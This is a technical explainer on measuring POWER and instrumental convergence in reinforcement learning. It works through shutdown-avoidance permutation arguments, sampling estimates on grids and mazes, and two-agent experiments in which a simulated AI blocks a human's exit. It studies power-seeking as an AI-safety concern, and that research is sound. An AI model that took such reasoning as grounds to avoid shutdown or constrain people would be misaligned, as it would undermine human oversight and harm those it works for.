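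For the shutdown grid, this gives the earlier figure without random draws. If the eleven cells all have different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in exactly 1/11 of all assignments. A farsighted agent should therefore avoid shutdown in the other 10/11, even if the original reward function made shutdown the best outcome.

Discounting still limits the result. As with fork and corridor, having more end states is enough only at γ = 1.

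Counting permutations also gives them all equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. For example, a designer who wants a robot to accept shutdown chooses its rewards for that purpose. Many reward functions also depend on a few features, such as the distance to a target, and a permuted version may be impossible to express using those features.

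Turner argued that a preference for simple reward functions doesn't avoid the problem. If a program computes a reward function that favours shutdown, a short piece of extra code can swap two states' rewards so that the result favours staying active. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a reward function's weight, and the extra code takes c bits. The reward functions that favour staying active then have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total weight of those that favour shutdown. If c is 20, this lower bound is only about one millionth. Turner expected the true ratio to be much higher, because many other swaps would also work, but the proof doesn't establish that.

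The permutation theorems still depend on which states the model contains. If the agent can choose between k versions of shutdown, one of them has the highest reward in k/(k+10) of all assignments. When k is above 10, the same swapping argument shows that most permutations favour shutdown. Most still favour avoiding any particular version, but the agent can do that by choosing another version of shutdown.

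The model matters just as much for damage to objects. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the available options. That is plausible if "broken" is a single state. But if the state records the position of every shard and the robot can push the shards around, the broken vase can be arranged in far more ways than the intact one, so a farsighted robot would break it under most permutations.

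## A three-by-three grid: estimating POWER by sampling

A three-by-three grid has only nine states, but calculating its POWER exactly would take a long time. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. It therefore has three possible next cells from a corner, four from the middle of a side (an edge cell) and five from the centre, which makes 3⁴ × 4⁴ × 5 = 103,680 policies. Exact integration would also require the volumes of nine-dimensional polytopes.

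Sampling avoids the geometry, because finding the best plan for one known reward function is easy.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (the forum name of Simon Suo) (2022) scaled up a series of experiments that had begun with a heat map of this grid. They used uniform independent rewards. On their map, an agent in the centre has more POWER than an agent in a corner, and they give two reasons. The centre offers more immediate moves, and it is closer to the other cells. No cell is more than two steps from the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. The number of immediate moves matters most to a myopic agent, and the shorter distances matter most to a farsighted one.

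### The procedure

1. Draw a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the nine cells.
2. Set the value V of every cell to zero. Then replace each cell's value with its reward plus γ times the highest current value among the possible next cells. One pass over the whole grid is a sweep. Repeat the sweeps until the values barely change.
3. Subtract each cell's own reward from its value.
4. Multiply the result by (1−γ)/γ.
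5. Go back to step 1 with new rewards. After N reward functions, average the N results for each cell.

Step 2 is value iteration. After k sweeps, a cell's value is the most the agent could collect from there if the process ended after k rewards, including the starting cell's reward. More sweeps bring the value closer to the cell's optimal value in a process that never ends.

Only the rewards are random here. The program is given the exact result of each move, so it doesn't need to learn by trial and error. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has separate sections on finding the optimal policy in a known model and learning values from samples of the model.

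Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, has an alternative to steps 3 and 4 that multiplies the value of the cell the agent moves to first by 1−γ. The answer is the same, because subtracting the current reward from V leaves γ times that cell's value. This version never divides by γ, which is convenient when γ is tiny.

### One reward function worked by hand

Suppose γ is 1/2 and the program draws these rewards:

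| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the first sweep all the old values are zero, so each cell's value becomes its own reward. In the second sweep, the agent at top left can choose between values of 0.2 (staying), 0.7 (moving right) and 0.5 (moving down). The new value of top left is therefore

0.2 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.55

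The same sweep raises the top middle cell from 0.7 to 1.05. The third sweep then sets the top left cell to 0.2 + 1/2 × 1.05 = 0.725. The top left value converges to 0.9, and each sweep halves the remaining gap.

Subtracting the cell's own 0.2 from 0.9 leaves 0.7. At γ = 1/2 the factor (1−γ)/γ is 1, so this reward function contributes 0.7 to the average for top left.

That 0.7 is the reward of the top middle cell, where the agent goes and then stays. The cell with reward 0.9 is two steps further on, but to reach it the agent would first have to pass through a cell with reward 0.4 or 0.1. From top middle, staying is worth 1.4 in total and leaving is worth 1.35. At γ = 0.9, the agent leaves and collects 0.7, then 0.4, then 0.9 at every later step, and the contribution rises to 0.07 + 0.036 + 0.729 = 0.835.

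### How many sweeps

Stopping after k sweeps leaves out every reward from step k onwards. With rewards of at most 1, those add up to no more than γᵏ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns this into an error in POWER of at most

γ^(k−1)

For an error of no more than 0.001, the program needs this many sweeps:

| Discount rate γ | Sweeps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 689 |
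| 0.999 | 6,906 |

Simulating a farsighted agent takes many sweeps even on a tiny grid, because the number of sweeps depends on γ and not on the number of cells. Each sweep of this grid looks up 33 next cells, so 10,000 reward functions at γ = 0.99 take about 230 million lookups. An ordinary computer can still do this quickly.

Most programs stop when no value has changed by more than some tolerance in a sweep, rather than after a fixed number of sweeps. The error remaining in V is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest change in the last sweep, and the rescaling multiplies that error by (1−γ)/γ, which cancels the factor. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore keeps the error in each POWER contribution to at most 0.001.

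When value iteration starts from zero, this error always makes the values too low, and drawing more reward functions doesn't reduce it. At γ = 0.99, a program that stopped after 100 sweeps would print about 0.57 in every cell instead of about 0.90. After 50 sweeps it would print about 0.35, which is impossible because POWER can't be below 1/2 with these rewards.

The colours would probably look fine in both cases. After a few dozen sweeps, the agent's best plan under most reward functions already ends in the cell with the highest reward, wherever it starts. Every cell's estimate then leaves out nearly the same future rewards, so the differences between cells are close to correct, but all nine estimates are far too low.

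### How many reward functions

The other source of error is random sampling. Each reward function contributes a number between 0 and 1 to a cell's average, so the standard deviation of these numbers is at most 1/2. The standard error of an average over N reward functions is therefore at most 1/(2√N).

The error on this grid is smaller than that. A myopic agent in a corner gets the best of three draws, which has a standard deviation of 0.19. An agent with γ near 1 gets close to the best of nine, which has a standard deviation of 0.09 because the best of nine draws is nearly always high.

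| Reward functions N | Upper limit on the standard error | Corner, γ near 0 | Any cell, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Each extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many reward functions. Raising γ makes each reward function slower to solve but reduces the number needed for the same precision.

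The thesis gives a guarantee that holds for any environment and any γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2·exp(−2Nε²)

For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the bound is less than one in a thousand. For ε = 0.01 it is 27%, but the formula allows for the worst possible spread of results. At a myopic corner, an error of 0.01 is more than five standard errors, and its actual probability is below one in a million.

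Since value iteration takes polynomial time at any fixed γ below 1, Turner concludes that sampling approximates POWER efficiently. In the thesis, Turner only conjectures that POWER can also be computed efficiently. A companion result gives sampling bounds for optimality probability without requiring bounded rewards.

### Use the same draws for every cell

Value iteration solves the whole grid at once, so each sampled reward function gives a value for all nine cells. Using the same samples for every cell is faster than drawing new reward functions for each cell, and it makes comparisons between cells much more precise.

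At γ = 0.99, the contributions of the centre and a corner under any one reward function differ by at most 2(1−γ), or 0.02, because the agent can walk from one to the other in two steps. With N = 10,000, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most 0.0002 if the draws are shared, compared with about 0.0013 if they are separate. The true difference is less than 0.005, so the error from separate draws could easily obscure it.

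For a myopic agent, shared draws reduce the standard error of the difference only modestly, from 0.0024 to 0.0019, because the centre and a corner have only two possible next cells in common.

Sharing draws between cells can hide sampling error. If the 10,000 draws contain slightly too many high rewards, all nine cells of a map at γ = 0.99 will be too high. Cells that should be equal will then agree closely but still be wrong by 0.001. Similarly, a curve of POWER against γ that uses the same draws at every γ will look smooth however small the sample is.

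At high γ, the program can reduce the standard error without extra draws. The highest of the nine rewards has an expected value of 9/10, so the program can record how far each contribution falls short of the highest reward in that draw, average the shortfalls and subtract the average from 0.9. At γ = 0.99, no shortfall exceeds 0.03, since the agent crosses at most three cells on its way to the best one. The standard error drops from 0.0009 to at most 0.00015.

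### Checking a map without running any code

Rotating or reflecting the grid can move any corner to any other corner, and any edge cell to any other edge cell. The true map therefore contains only three different values, one for corners, one for edges and one for the centre. If the estimates for two corners differ, the difference is sampling error or a bug. For a myopic agent and N = 10,000, estimates for two opposite corners should differ by about 0.003, and a gap of 0.02 would be a reason to check the code. Averaging the four corner estimates also reduces the standard error from 0.0019 to 0.0012.

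The n/(n+1) rule gives POWER at both ends of the range of γ. As γ approaches 0, the agent gets the best of its possible next cells, so POWER tends to 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 on an edge and 5/6 in the centre. As γ approaches 1, POWER tends to 9/10 in every cell, because the agent can reach any of the nine cells and stay there.

Real maps use a γ slightly away from these limits. At γ = 0.01, the correction comes almost entirely from the second step. In a corner, the agent's best next cell is one of the two neighbours with probability 2/3, and moving there brings two new cells within reach. The best of five draws averages 1/12 more than the best of three, so POWER exceeds 3/4 by about 0.01 × 2/3 × 1/12, or 0.0006. The corrections for the edge and the centre are smaller still, and all three are too small to detect with a sample of 10,000.

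Several common mistakes leave a recognisable set of numbers on a map with a low γ:

| What the program does | Corner | Edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Doesn't let the agent stay in place | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Lets the agent leave one side and re-enter at the opposite side | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Averages (1−γ)V without subtracting the current reward | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

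The first mistake also matters at high γ. As in the tetrahedral graph, an agent that has to keep moving can't stay in the best cell, so its POWER remains below 9/10.

Between the two limits no short formula exists, but simple arguments bound each value within a narrow range. The formula for time-uniform states gives an upper bound based on the number of cells reachable at each step. From a corner, three cells are reachable at the first step, six at the second, eight at the third and nine from then on. From an edge the numbers are four, seven and nine, and from the centre they are five and nine.

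For a lower limit, suppose the agent always walks to the cell with the highest reward by some shortest path, chosen without looking at the rewards on the way. Each cell it crosses pays 0.45 less on average than its destination, because the highest reward averages 0.9 and the others average half of that. Starting from a corner, it crosses no cells if the best cell is within one step, one cell if it is two steps away, and so on, which comes to 10/9 cells on average. The averages for an edge and the centre are 7/9 and 4/9. Each crossing lowers the average reward per step by at most 0.45 × (1−γ), so POWER is at least

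- corner: 0.9 − 0.50 × (1−γ)
- edge: 0.9 − 0.35 × (1−γ)
- centre: 0.9 − 0.20 × (1−γ)

These limits are weak at low γ. But the agent can stay in every cell, so POWER never falls as γ rises, and the values at γ near 0 are lower limits as well. Using whichever lower limit is higher gives:

| γ | Corner | Edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 to 0.813 | 0.800 to 0.844 | 0.833 to 0.867 |
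| 0.9 | 0.850 to 0.880 | 0.865 to 0.888 | 0.880 to 0.893 |
| 0.99 | 0.895 to 0.898 | 0.897 to 0.899 | 0.898 to 0.899 |
| near 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

If an estimate falls outside its range by more than a few standard errors, the program has a bug or the environment differs from the one described.

The table also shows that a longer horizon raises POWER in every cell of the open grid, but most in the corners, so the differences between cells nearly disappear. The centre's POWER exceeds a corner's by 0.083 when γ is near 0 and by less than 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A farsighted agent loses very little by starting in a corner because it can reach any cell in a few steps.

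### POWERplay

The software behind the published map is POWERplay, a Python package. Gladstone AI, a company that Harris co-founded, built it for internal research and then released it as open source. *Power Seeking (AI)*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, dates the release to 24 October 2022, twelve days after the post with the three-by-three map.

POWERplay takes a user's description of an environment with one or two agents, estimates the POWER of each state, and draws the figures. It can also regenerate any figure from the series of posts. The download is about 500 megabytes, largely because it includes finished example runs that new users can compare with their own output. Harris expected a graduate student with some Python experience to be reproducing the experiments within an hour and to have new results within a week.

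Part of the program's purpose was to make thought experiments easy to test. One reader of the first post asked whether a baby would count as more powerful than an adult, since every decision in a finite life closes off some options. Harris thought so, and suggested adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a set number of turns and can never leave. The program could then track how POWER changes as the end approaches. In a grid like this one, the state would have to include the number of turns left as well as the agent's cell, so a life of ten turns would need about ten copies of the grid.

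Harris also suggested plotting POWER along the path of an agent that pursues a particular goal, and expected POWER to rise as the agent moves to a well-connected position and fall as it approaches its target. The three-by-three grid can show only part of this, because a large fall requires moves that the agent can't undo. An agent that walks from one corner to the opposite one through the centre gains POWER for two steps and loses it over the next two. But it can always walk back, so at γ = 0.99 its POWER rises and falls by less than 0.005.

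POWERplay was the last instalment of the series, and the index of *Experiments in instrumental convergence* lists nothing after it.

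## A maze at different discount rates: what the heat maps show

In the open three-by-three grid, the differences in POWER between cells almost disappear as the agent becomes farsighted. Walls lengthen the agent's routes and make the differences larger. Harris and simonsdsuo ran the same calculation, again with uniform independent rewards, in a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open cells. The agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent open cell.

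Two heat maps show the maze at γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and an animation covers the values between them. The brightest cells are junctions in many parts of the maze at γ = 0.01, but a few cells near the middle at γ = 0.99. POWER itself becomes more evenly spread over the maze as γ increases, which the maps don't show because their colours represent only relative differences. Harris writes that instrumental value "concentrates" in fewer and fewer central states as the planning horizon grows, which describes the movement of the brightest cells but not the distribution of POWER.

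### Three levels at γ = 0.01

A nearly myopic agent gets the highest reward among the cells it can occupy next, so we can predict the first map by counting those cells, including the one it is already in.

| Type of cell | Possible next cells | POWER, γ near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 2/3 (0.667) |
| Corridor | 3 | 3/4 (0.750) |
| Junction of three branches | 4 | 4/5 (0.800) |

At γ = 0.01, the second step adds less than 0.001 to each of these values.

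The published map has the predicted pattern. Harris reports that POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. It is also roughly the same at all cells of one type, so a junction at the edge of the maze has about as much POWER as one in the middle.

Harris then compares two junctions, one at least ten steps from the bottom right cell of the maze and the other at most seven steps from every cell. Each offers three moves and the option to stay, so they have about the same POWER at γ = 0.01. For a farsighted agent, the second junction is better because it is closer to the rest of the maze.

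### Why adjacent cells become nearly equal

Take two adjacent cells, A and B. An agent at A can move to B and then do whatever an agent already at B would have done. It collects B's reward on arrival and then gets everything else one step late. If the agent at B averages x per step, the agent at A averages at least

(1−γ) × (reward of B) + γx

This is less than x by (1−γ) × (x − reward of B). With rewards between 0 and 1, the second factor is at most 1, so A's POWER can't be more than 1−γ below B's. The argument also works with A and B swapped, which gives the smoothness bound that Turner and colleagues proved.

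With uniform rewards we can more than halve the bound. B's reward averages 1/2, and x averages B's POWER, which can't exceed 31/32 in this maze. The difference is therefore at most (1−γ) × 15/32, or 0.0047 at γ = 0.99. If B is d steps away, the agent at A can walk there by a fixed path, and the same reasoning gives a limit of

(1−γ^d) × 15/32

Every cell is within seven steps of Harris's second junction, so at γ = 0.99 every cell's POWER is within about 0.03 of that junction's. At γ = 0.01, a junction and a dead end differ in POWER by 0.13.

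As γ approaches 1, all the differences vanish, and every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, or about 0.969.

### What sets the ranking near γ = 1

When γ is close to 1, the agent nearly always ends up in the cell with the highest reward, wherever it starts. The starting cell affects only how much reward the agent loses on the way. At each cell it crosses, it loses the difference between the highest reward and that cell's reward. Near γ = 1,

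POWER ≈ 31/32 − (1−γ) × L

where L is the total reward that the agent loses on the way, averaged over reward functions.

As in the three-by-three grid, the agent loses half of the highest reward's average for each cell it crosses. Here that loss is 31/64. If only one route leads to each destination, L is 31/64 times the average number of cells crossed. The best cell is equally likely to be any of the 31, so the agent crosses the fewest cells on average if it starts near the centre.

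A nine-cell maze in the shape of the letter H is small enough to work out by hand. It has two uprights of three cells each, joined at their middles by a bar of three cells. The middles of the uprights are junctions, and the four tips are dead ends. With nine cells, an agent that crosses a cell again loses 0.45 reward on average.

From the middle of the bar, the agent crosses no cells if the best cell is the one it is in or an adjacent one. It crosses one cell to reach either junction and two to reach any of the four tips. These crossings add up to 10 over the nine equally likely destinations, so L is 0.45 × 10/9, or 0.50. The same count for the other cells gives:

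| Starting cell | POWER, γ near 0 | Crossings over nine destinations | L | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the bar | 0.750 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.895 |
| Either end of the bar | 0.750 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.895 |
| Junction | 0.800 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.893 |
| Tip of an upright | 0.667 | 21 | 1.05 | 0.890 |

The junctions have the most POWER for a myopic agent, but all three cells of the bar have more than the junctions for a farsighted one. A junction's extra branch leads only to a dead end, and an agent at a junction is far from the best cell if that cell is on the other side. At γ = 0.99, the middle of the bar has about 0.0005 more POWER than its ends, a difference that doesn't show when the values are rounded to three decimals.

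The formula for POWER near γ = 1 slightly underestimates POWER at lower γ, because it assumes that the agent always goes to the best cell. An agent sometimes does better by going to a closer cell that is almost as good. In Harris's maze, the highest reward exceeds the second highest by 1/32 on average. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses about that much by crossing six or seven cells.

### Does POWER concentrate?

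In the H-shaped maze, POWER becomes less concentrated as γ increases. The share held by the two cells with the most POWER falls from 24.6% of the total when γ is near 0 to 22.3% at γ = 0.99. If all nine cells had equal POWER, those two would hold 22.2%.

The central cells stand out on Harris's farsighted map because of the colour scale. According to a footnote, each frame of the animation has its own scale, from that frame's lowest POWER to its highest. A cell can therefore get darker while its POWER rises. In the H-shaped maze, a junction's POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.893, but its colour drops from the top of the scale to less than two thirds of the way up.

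Harris's two maps differ more in overall POWER than the cells within either map differ from one another. From the second junction, the agent crosses at most six cells, so the formula gives that junction a POWER of at least 0.94 at γ = 0.99. Every other cell's POWER is within about 0.03 of the junction's. The darkest cell on the farsighted map therefore has a POWER above 0.9, while a junction on the myopic map has only about 0.8.

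Harris notes in another footnote that the claim about concentration concerns relative POWER at a given horizon. As a claim about colours, it fits the published maps but isn't a general rule. In the H-shaped maze, only the two junctions are in the top tenth of the colour scale when γ is near 0, but all three cells of the bar are in it when γ is near 1.

Many larger grids probably follow the pattern. When γ is near 0, POWER depends only on the number of possible next cells, which is between two and five in a connected grid, so many cells tie for the highest value. When γ is near 1, POWER depends on the distances to all the other cells, and few cells have exactly the same average distance.

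Harris took the pattern as a hint that farsighted agents might compete for a few valuable positions, but cautioned that experiments with a single agent couldn't support firm conclusions. In the H-shaped maze, as γ increases, the advantage of starting in the middle of the bar rather than at a tip shrinks when measured in POWER but grows when measured in total discounted reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent that starts in the middle collects about half a unit more total discounted reward than one that starts at a tip. At γ = 0.01, the difference is less than a thousandth of a unit.

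But the advantage approaches a limit of 0.55, while the total reward grows without limit and is already about 88 at γ = 0.99. The advantage is small because starting at the tip lowers the agent's reward only during its first few steps. A position would be worth much more if it let an agent keep another out of good cells for a long time, which is possible in some mazes with two agents.

### A grid with 220 cells

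Harris found the same shift on an irregular grid with 220 open cells, shaped like a robot's face within a 20×20 square. The nearby layout determines the pattern for a short-sighted agent, while longer distances matter for a farsighted one.

The post gives the discount rate of the short-sighted map as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another. The two rates would produce nearly the same picture but different numbers in the cells. At γ = 0.1, the second step has ten times as much weight as at 0.01 and can raise a cell's POWER by several thousandths.

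The size of the grid also affects how farsighted an agent with a given γ really is. On a grid of 220 cells, POWER can't exceed 220/221, or 0.995. At γ = 0.99, two cells 30 steps apart could differ by as much as

(1 − 0.99³⁰) × (220/221 − 1/2) ≈ 0.13

This difference is as large as the one between a junction and a dead end for a myopic agent. A discount rate that nearly removes the differences on a small map can therefore leave substantial differences on a large one.

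The agent also has less reason to walk to the best cell. With 220 cells, the highest reward exceeds the second highest by only 0.0045 on average, and at γ = 0.99 each cell the agent crosses lowers its discounted average reward by about 0.005, so it will often settle for a high-reward cell nearby. POWER then depends more on how many cells are within a moderate walk than on the average distance to all 220.

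### Closeness and other measures of centrality

Network researchers have simpler ways to measure how central a position is. Degree centrality counts a cell's neighbours. Closeness centrality is the reciprocal of a cell's average distance to all the other cells. Both require only the maze's layout, not rewards or a discount rate.

In these mazes, degree and closeness each rank the cells as POWER does at one end of the range of γ. When γ is near 0, POWER depends only on the number of neighbours, so degree gives the right ranking. When γ is near 1 and the maze has no loops, POWER depends on the average number of cells the agent crosses, which rises and falls with the average distance to the other cells, so closeness gives the right ranking. In the H-shaped maze, the junctions have the highest degree and the middle of the bar has the highest closeness.

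Turner and colleagues rejected both measures of power in their early preprint, arguing that degree ignores the agent's control beyond the next step and that closeness measures distance rather than control. They see a similar problem with counting reachable states. It doesn't distinguish an environment where the agent can spend only a single step in a certain state from one where it can pick whichever of two states has the higher reward and stay there.

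Closeness can miss differences in POWER, as the tetrahedral graph shows. Each of its four states is one step from the other three, whether or not the agent can stay where it is, so closeness is the same in both versions. But as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 4/5 if the agent can stay and 7/10 if it must keep moving. This objection doesn't apply to Harris's mazes, because the agent can stand still in every cell.

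Closeness can still be misleading in a maze with loops, because it doesn't account for the choice between routes. From the centre of the three-by-three grid, the agent can reach a corner through either of two edge cells. It picks the one with the higher reward and loses 0.3 on average, compared with 0.45 if it had only one route.

A choice of routes can reverse the ranking by closeness. Suppose a two-by-two block of cells has a corridor of seven cells attached to one corner. The diagonally opposite corner of the block is 46 steps from the other ten cells in total, and the second-to-last corridor cell is 44 steps from the others, so closeness ranks the corridor cell higher. But an agent in the opposite corner has two routes to eight of the ten other cells. L is 1.39 there and 1.40 in the corridor cell, so POWER near γ = 1 ranks the opposite corner higher. At γ = 0.99 the difference in POWER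 is about 0.0001, which would be invisible on most maps.

### POWER doesn't always rise with γ

POWER is an average per step, so it can fall as the planning horizon grows, even though optimal value rises. This happens at the lower left state in the 2021 paper's example. Harris's footnote on relative POWER is therefore also mistaken in saying that absolute POWER always increases with the horizon because optimal value does.

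The footnote adds that a farsighted agent can "consider strictly more options" than a short-sighted one. But in the definition of POWER, both agents choose from the same policies and know every reward, and they differ only in how they weight earlier and later rewards.

The footnote's conclusion is correct for Harris's grids, but for a different reason. The agent can stay put in any cell, so by the slow-motion argument POWER never falls.

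A small maze shows what happens without that option. Three dead ends surround a single junction, and the agent must move at every step. Starting from the junction, it visits the best of the three dead ends, returns to the junction and repeats this forever. The best dead end averages 3/4 and the junction averages 1/2, so

POWER(junction, γ) = (3/4 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

The junction's POWER falls from 3/4 to 5/8 as γ goes from 0 to 1. If the agent could stay in place, the junction's POWER would be 4/5 at every γ, since all four cells would be available at the next step.

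### Drawing the maps

A few choices would make maps like these easier to read:

- **Use one colour scale for every γ.** In a maze with N cells and uniform rewards, a scale from 1/2 to N/(N+1) covers all possible values. Harris's animation would then show the whole maze getting brighter as the contrast between cells faded.
- **Plot the lost reward separately.** At high γ, a fixed scale makes all the cells look alike. To show the ranking, a second map can plot N/(N+1) minus POWER, divided by 1−γ. Near γ = 1 this is L, the average reward lost on the way to the best cell. In the H-shaped maze it ranges from 0.50 to 1.05. The division also multiplies any error by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so this map needs precise estimates.
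- **Print γ on every map and every frame of an animation.** A reader who wants to reproduce the 220-cell map has to choose between the two values in the post.
- **State the number of reward functions and whether all cells share them.** Harris's post doesn't give the sample size. In the 31-cell maze at γ = 0.99, 100 reward functions would give each cell's POWER a standard error of about 0.003. Adjacent cells differ by at most 0.0047, so with separate draws for each cell, sampling error could easily reverse their order.

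## Two agents in the maze: how one agent's POWER depends on the other

A lone farsighted agent loses little by starting in a bad cell, because it can walk to a better one, but a second agent can stand in its way. Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents in the 31-cell maze and calculated POWER for each. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and "the human" and "the AI" below refer to these simulated agents.

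A state now consists of both agents' positions, which makes 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The agents move at the same time and have the same discount rate. Their reward functions are independent of each other, and each has a separate uniform draw for every joint state.

### Training one agent after the other

For each pair of reward functions, the calculation has three steps:

1. The AI moves at random, and the human finds its optimal policy πₕ under that assumption.
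2. The program freezes πₕ, and the AI finds its optimal policy πₐ against it.
3. Both agents follow these policies, and the program works out what each one collects from every joint state.

Averaging over many pairs of reward functions gives two numbers for each joint state s:

POWERₕ(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[Vₕ(s | πₕ, πₐ) − Rₕ(s)]

POWERₐ(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*ₐ(s | πₕ) − Rₐ(s)]

The first formula in the post has the AI's reward where the human's should be. Both rewards average 1/2 here, so the error doesn't affect the result.

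Only the AI's formula has a star, because only the AI plays optimally in the world where the program measures POWER. The human's policy was the best response to an AI that moved at random. The AI no longer does, so the human's policy may now be a poor one, and the human's POWER is the average value of that policy. The proof that POWER can't fall below 1/2 assumed an optimal policy, so it doesn't apply to the human.

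The order of training reflects the assumption that an AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. It also avoids a technical problem. If each agent's policy had to be optimal against the other's, several pairs of policies could qualify, and POWER would depend on which pair the program picked.

### Reading the scatter plots

Harris and simonsdsuo summarise each experiment in a scatter plot with one point per joint state, showing the human's POWER on the horizontal axis and the AI's on the vertical axis. A state at the top left is good for the AI and bad for the human. If the agents always had identical rewards, they would have identical POWER in every state, and the points would lie on a rising diagonal. With independent rewards, the cloud of points slopes downwards.

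The correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 for a falling line to 1 for a rising one. The experiments cover two discount rates, with and without a rule that the agents can't share a cell. The rule removes 31 joint states and leaves 930.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

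All four clouds of points are loose. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 29% at −0.54, 20% at −0.45 and 10% at −0.32. The correlation would also be the same if every difference in POWER were a hundred times smaller, so it doesn't measure how much either agent could lose.

### A negative correlation without any conflict

When the agents can share a cell, neither can obstruct the other, so the negative correlation must have another cause. We can identify that cause when γ is near 0.

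Suppose the human has m possible next cells and the AI has n. The human's next reward depends on where both agents go. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it averages the n possible rewards for each of its m cells and goes to the cell with the highest average. The AI knows the human's frozen policy, so it takes the best of n rewards, as a lone agent would.

The AI's rewards are independent of the human's, so its choice is as good as random from the human's side. On average the human gets the best of m averages, each taken over n draws. Averages over more draws stay closer to 1/2, so the best of them is lower. This gives the human's POWER for each combination of cells:

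| Human's cell | AI at a dead end (n = 2) | AI in a corridor (n = 3) | AI at a junction (n = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end (m = 2) | 0.617 | 0.595 | 0.582 |
| Corridor (m = 3) | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.623 |
| Junction (m = 4) | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.649 |
| *AI's own POWER* | *0.667* | *0.750* | *0.800* |

The published heat maps at γ = 0.1 show the same pattern. The human has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI is at a dead end, while the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Harris and simonsdsuo highlight two states with the human in the same cell. The human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction, close to the values in the bottom row of the table.

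Applying the table to the nine-cell maze of the previous section gives a correlation of −0.49, close to the −0.54 in the larger maze. Yet the AI affects the human here only in ways that a randomly moving AI also would. Moving the AI from a dead end to a junction raises its own POWER and makes the human's rewards harder to plan for, and together these effects are enough to produce the negative correlation.

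A different choice of rewards would remove the negative correlation. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. Every human position occurs with every AI position, so the correlation over the 961 states would be exactly zero at any γ. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that when one agent moves, the other faces a completely new set of rewards. But they call the negative correlations "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and describe them as a consequence of independent goals. When the agents can pass through each other, independent goals lead to a negative correlation only if the agents' rewards also depend on each other's positions.

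If the reward is drawn independently for every pair of positions, a human who likes a certain cell when the AI is ten steps away may hate the same cell when the AI is eleven steps away. Someone could call this realistic because people do care what others around them are doing, but it is an extreme form of that.

### Short-sighted agents and adjacent cells

Forbidding overlap lets the agents obstruct each other. In the first of the two states above, the AI is next to the human and now blocks one of the human's moves. The human's POWER drops from 0.680 to 0.640. In the table, going from four next cells to three with n unchanged lowers POWER by about the same amount, from 0.673 to 0.642. In the second state the agents are further apart, and the human's POWER barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651. As a result, the human now has more POWER in the second state than in the first.

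The AI, like the human, now has less POWER when the two agents are adjacent. This adds points at the lower left of the scatter plot and weakens the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.45. A connected maze of 31 cells has at least 30 pairs of adjacent cells, so the agents are adjacent in at least 60 of the 930 joint states.

The maps support the claim that both agents would on average be better off starting apart. This is weaker than Harris and simonsdsuo's claim that the agents "collaborate" to avoid each other. Whether they move apart depends on their policies, and the human learned its policy against an AI that wandered at random. As the detour example showed, a state's POWER can also be a poor guide to where agents go.

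### The dead-end corridor

At γ = 0.99 the same rule strengthens the negative correlation, from −0.32 to −0.45. The heat maps show a likely reason. The upper right of the maze has a corridor with only one exit. The human has much less POWER in two cells of this corridor when the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. The AI's POWER is highest in these same states, which appear as a handful of points at the top left of the scatter plot.

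The AI gains from trapping the human because its own reward depends on both agents' positions. It has no interest in harming the human, whose rewards are unrelated to its own. Normally the human's frozen policy decides where the human goes, and the AI has to work around that. By blocking the exit, the AI can keep the human in a joint state that the human would otherwise leave. If the AI's reward depended only on its own cell, trapping the human would be of little use, since the AI would have to stay at the exit to keep it closed.

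A nearly myopic agent gains almost nothing from a trap that takes two moves to set. At γ = 0.1, everything after the second step has a weight of γ², or 1%. But discounting can't be the whole explanation, because that weight is already 81% at γ = 0.9, and Harris and simonsdsuo saw no benefit to the AI below that rate. They report that signs of blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them, but they don't show the data. The gain is probably small, because the AI can already reach many good joint states, and probably visible only when the AI loses almost nothing by walking to the right place first.

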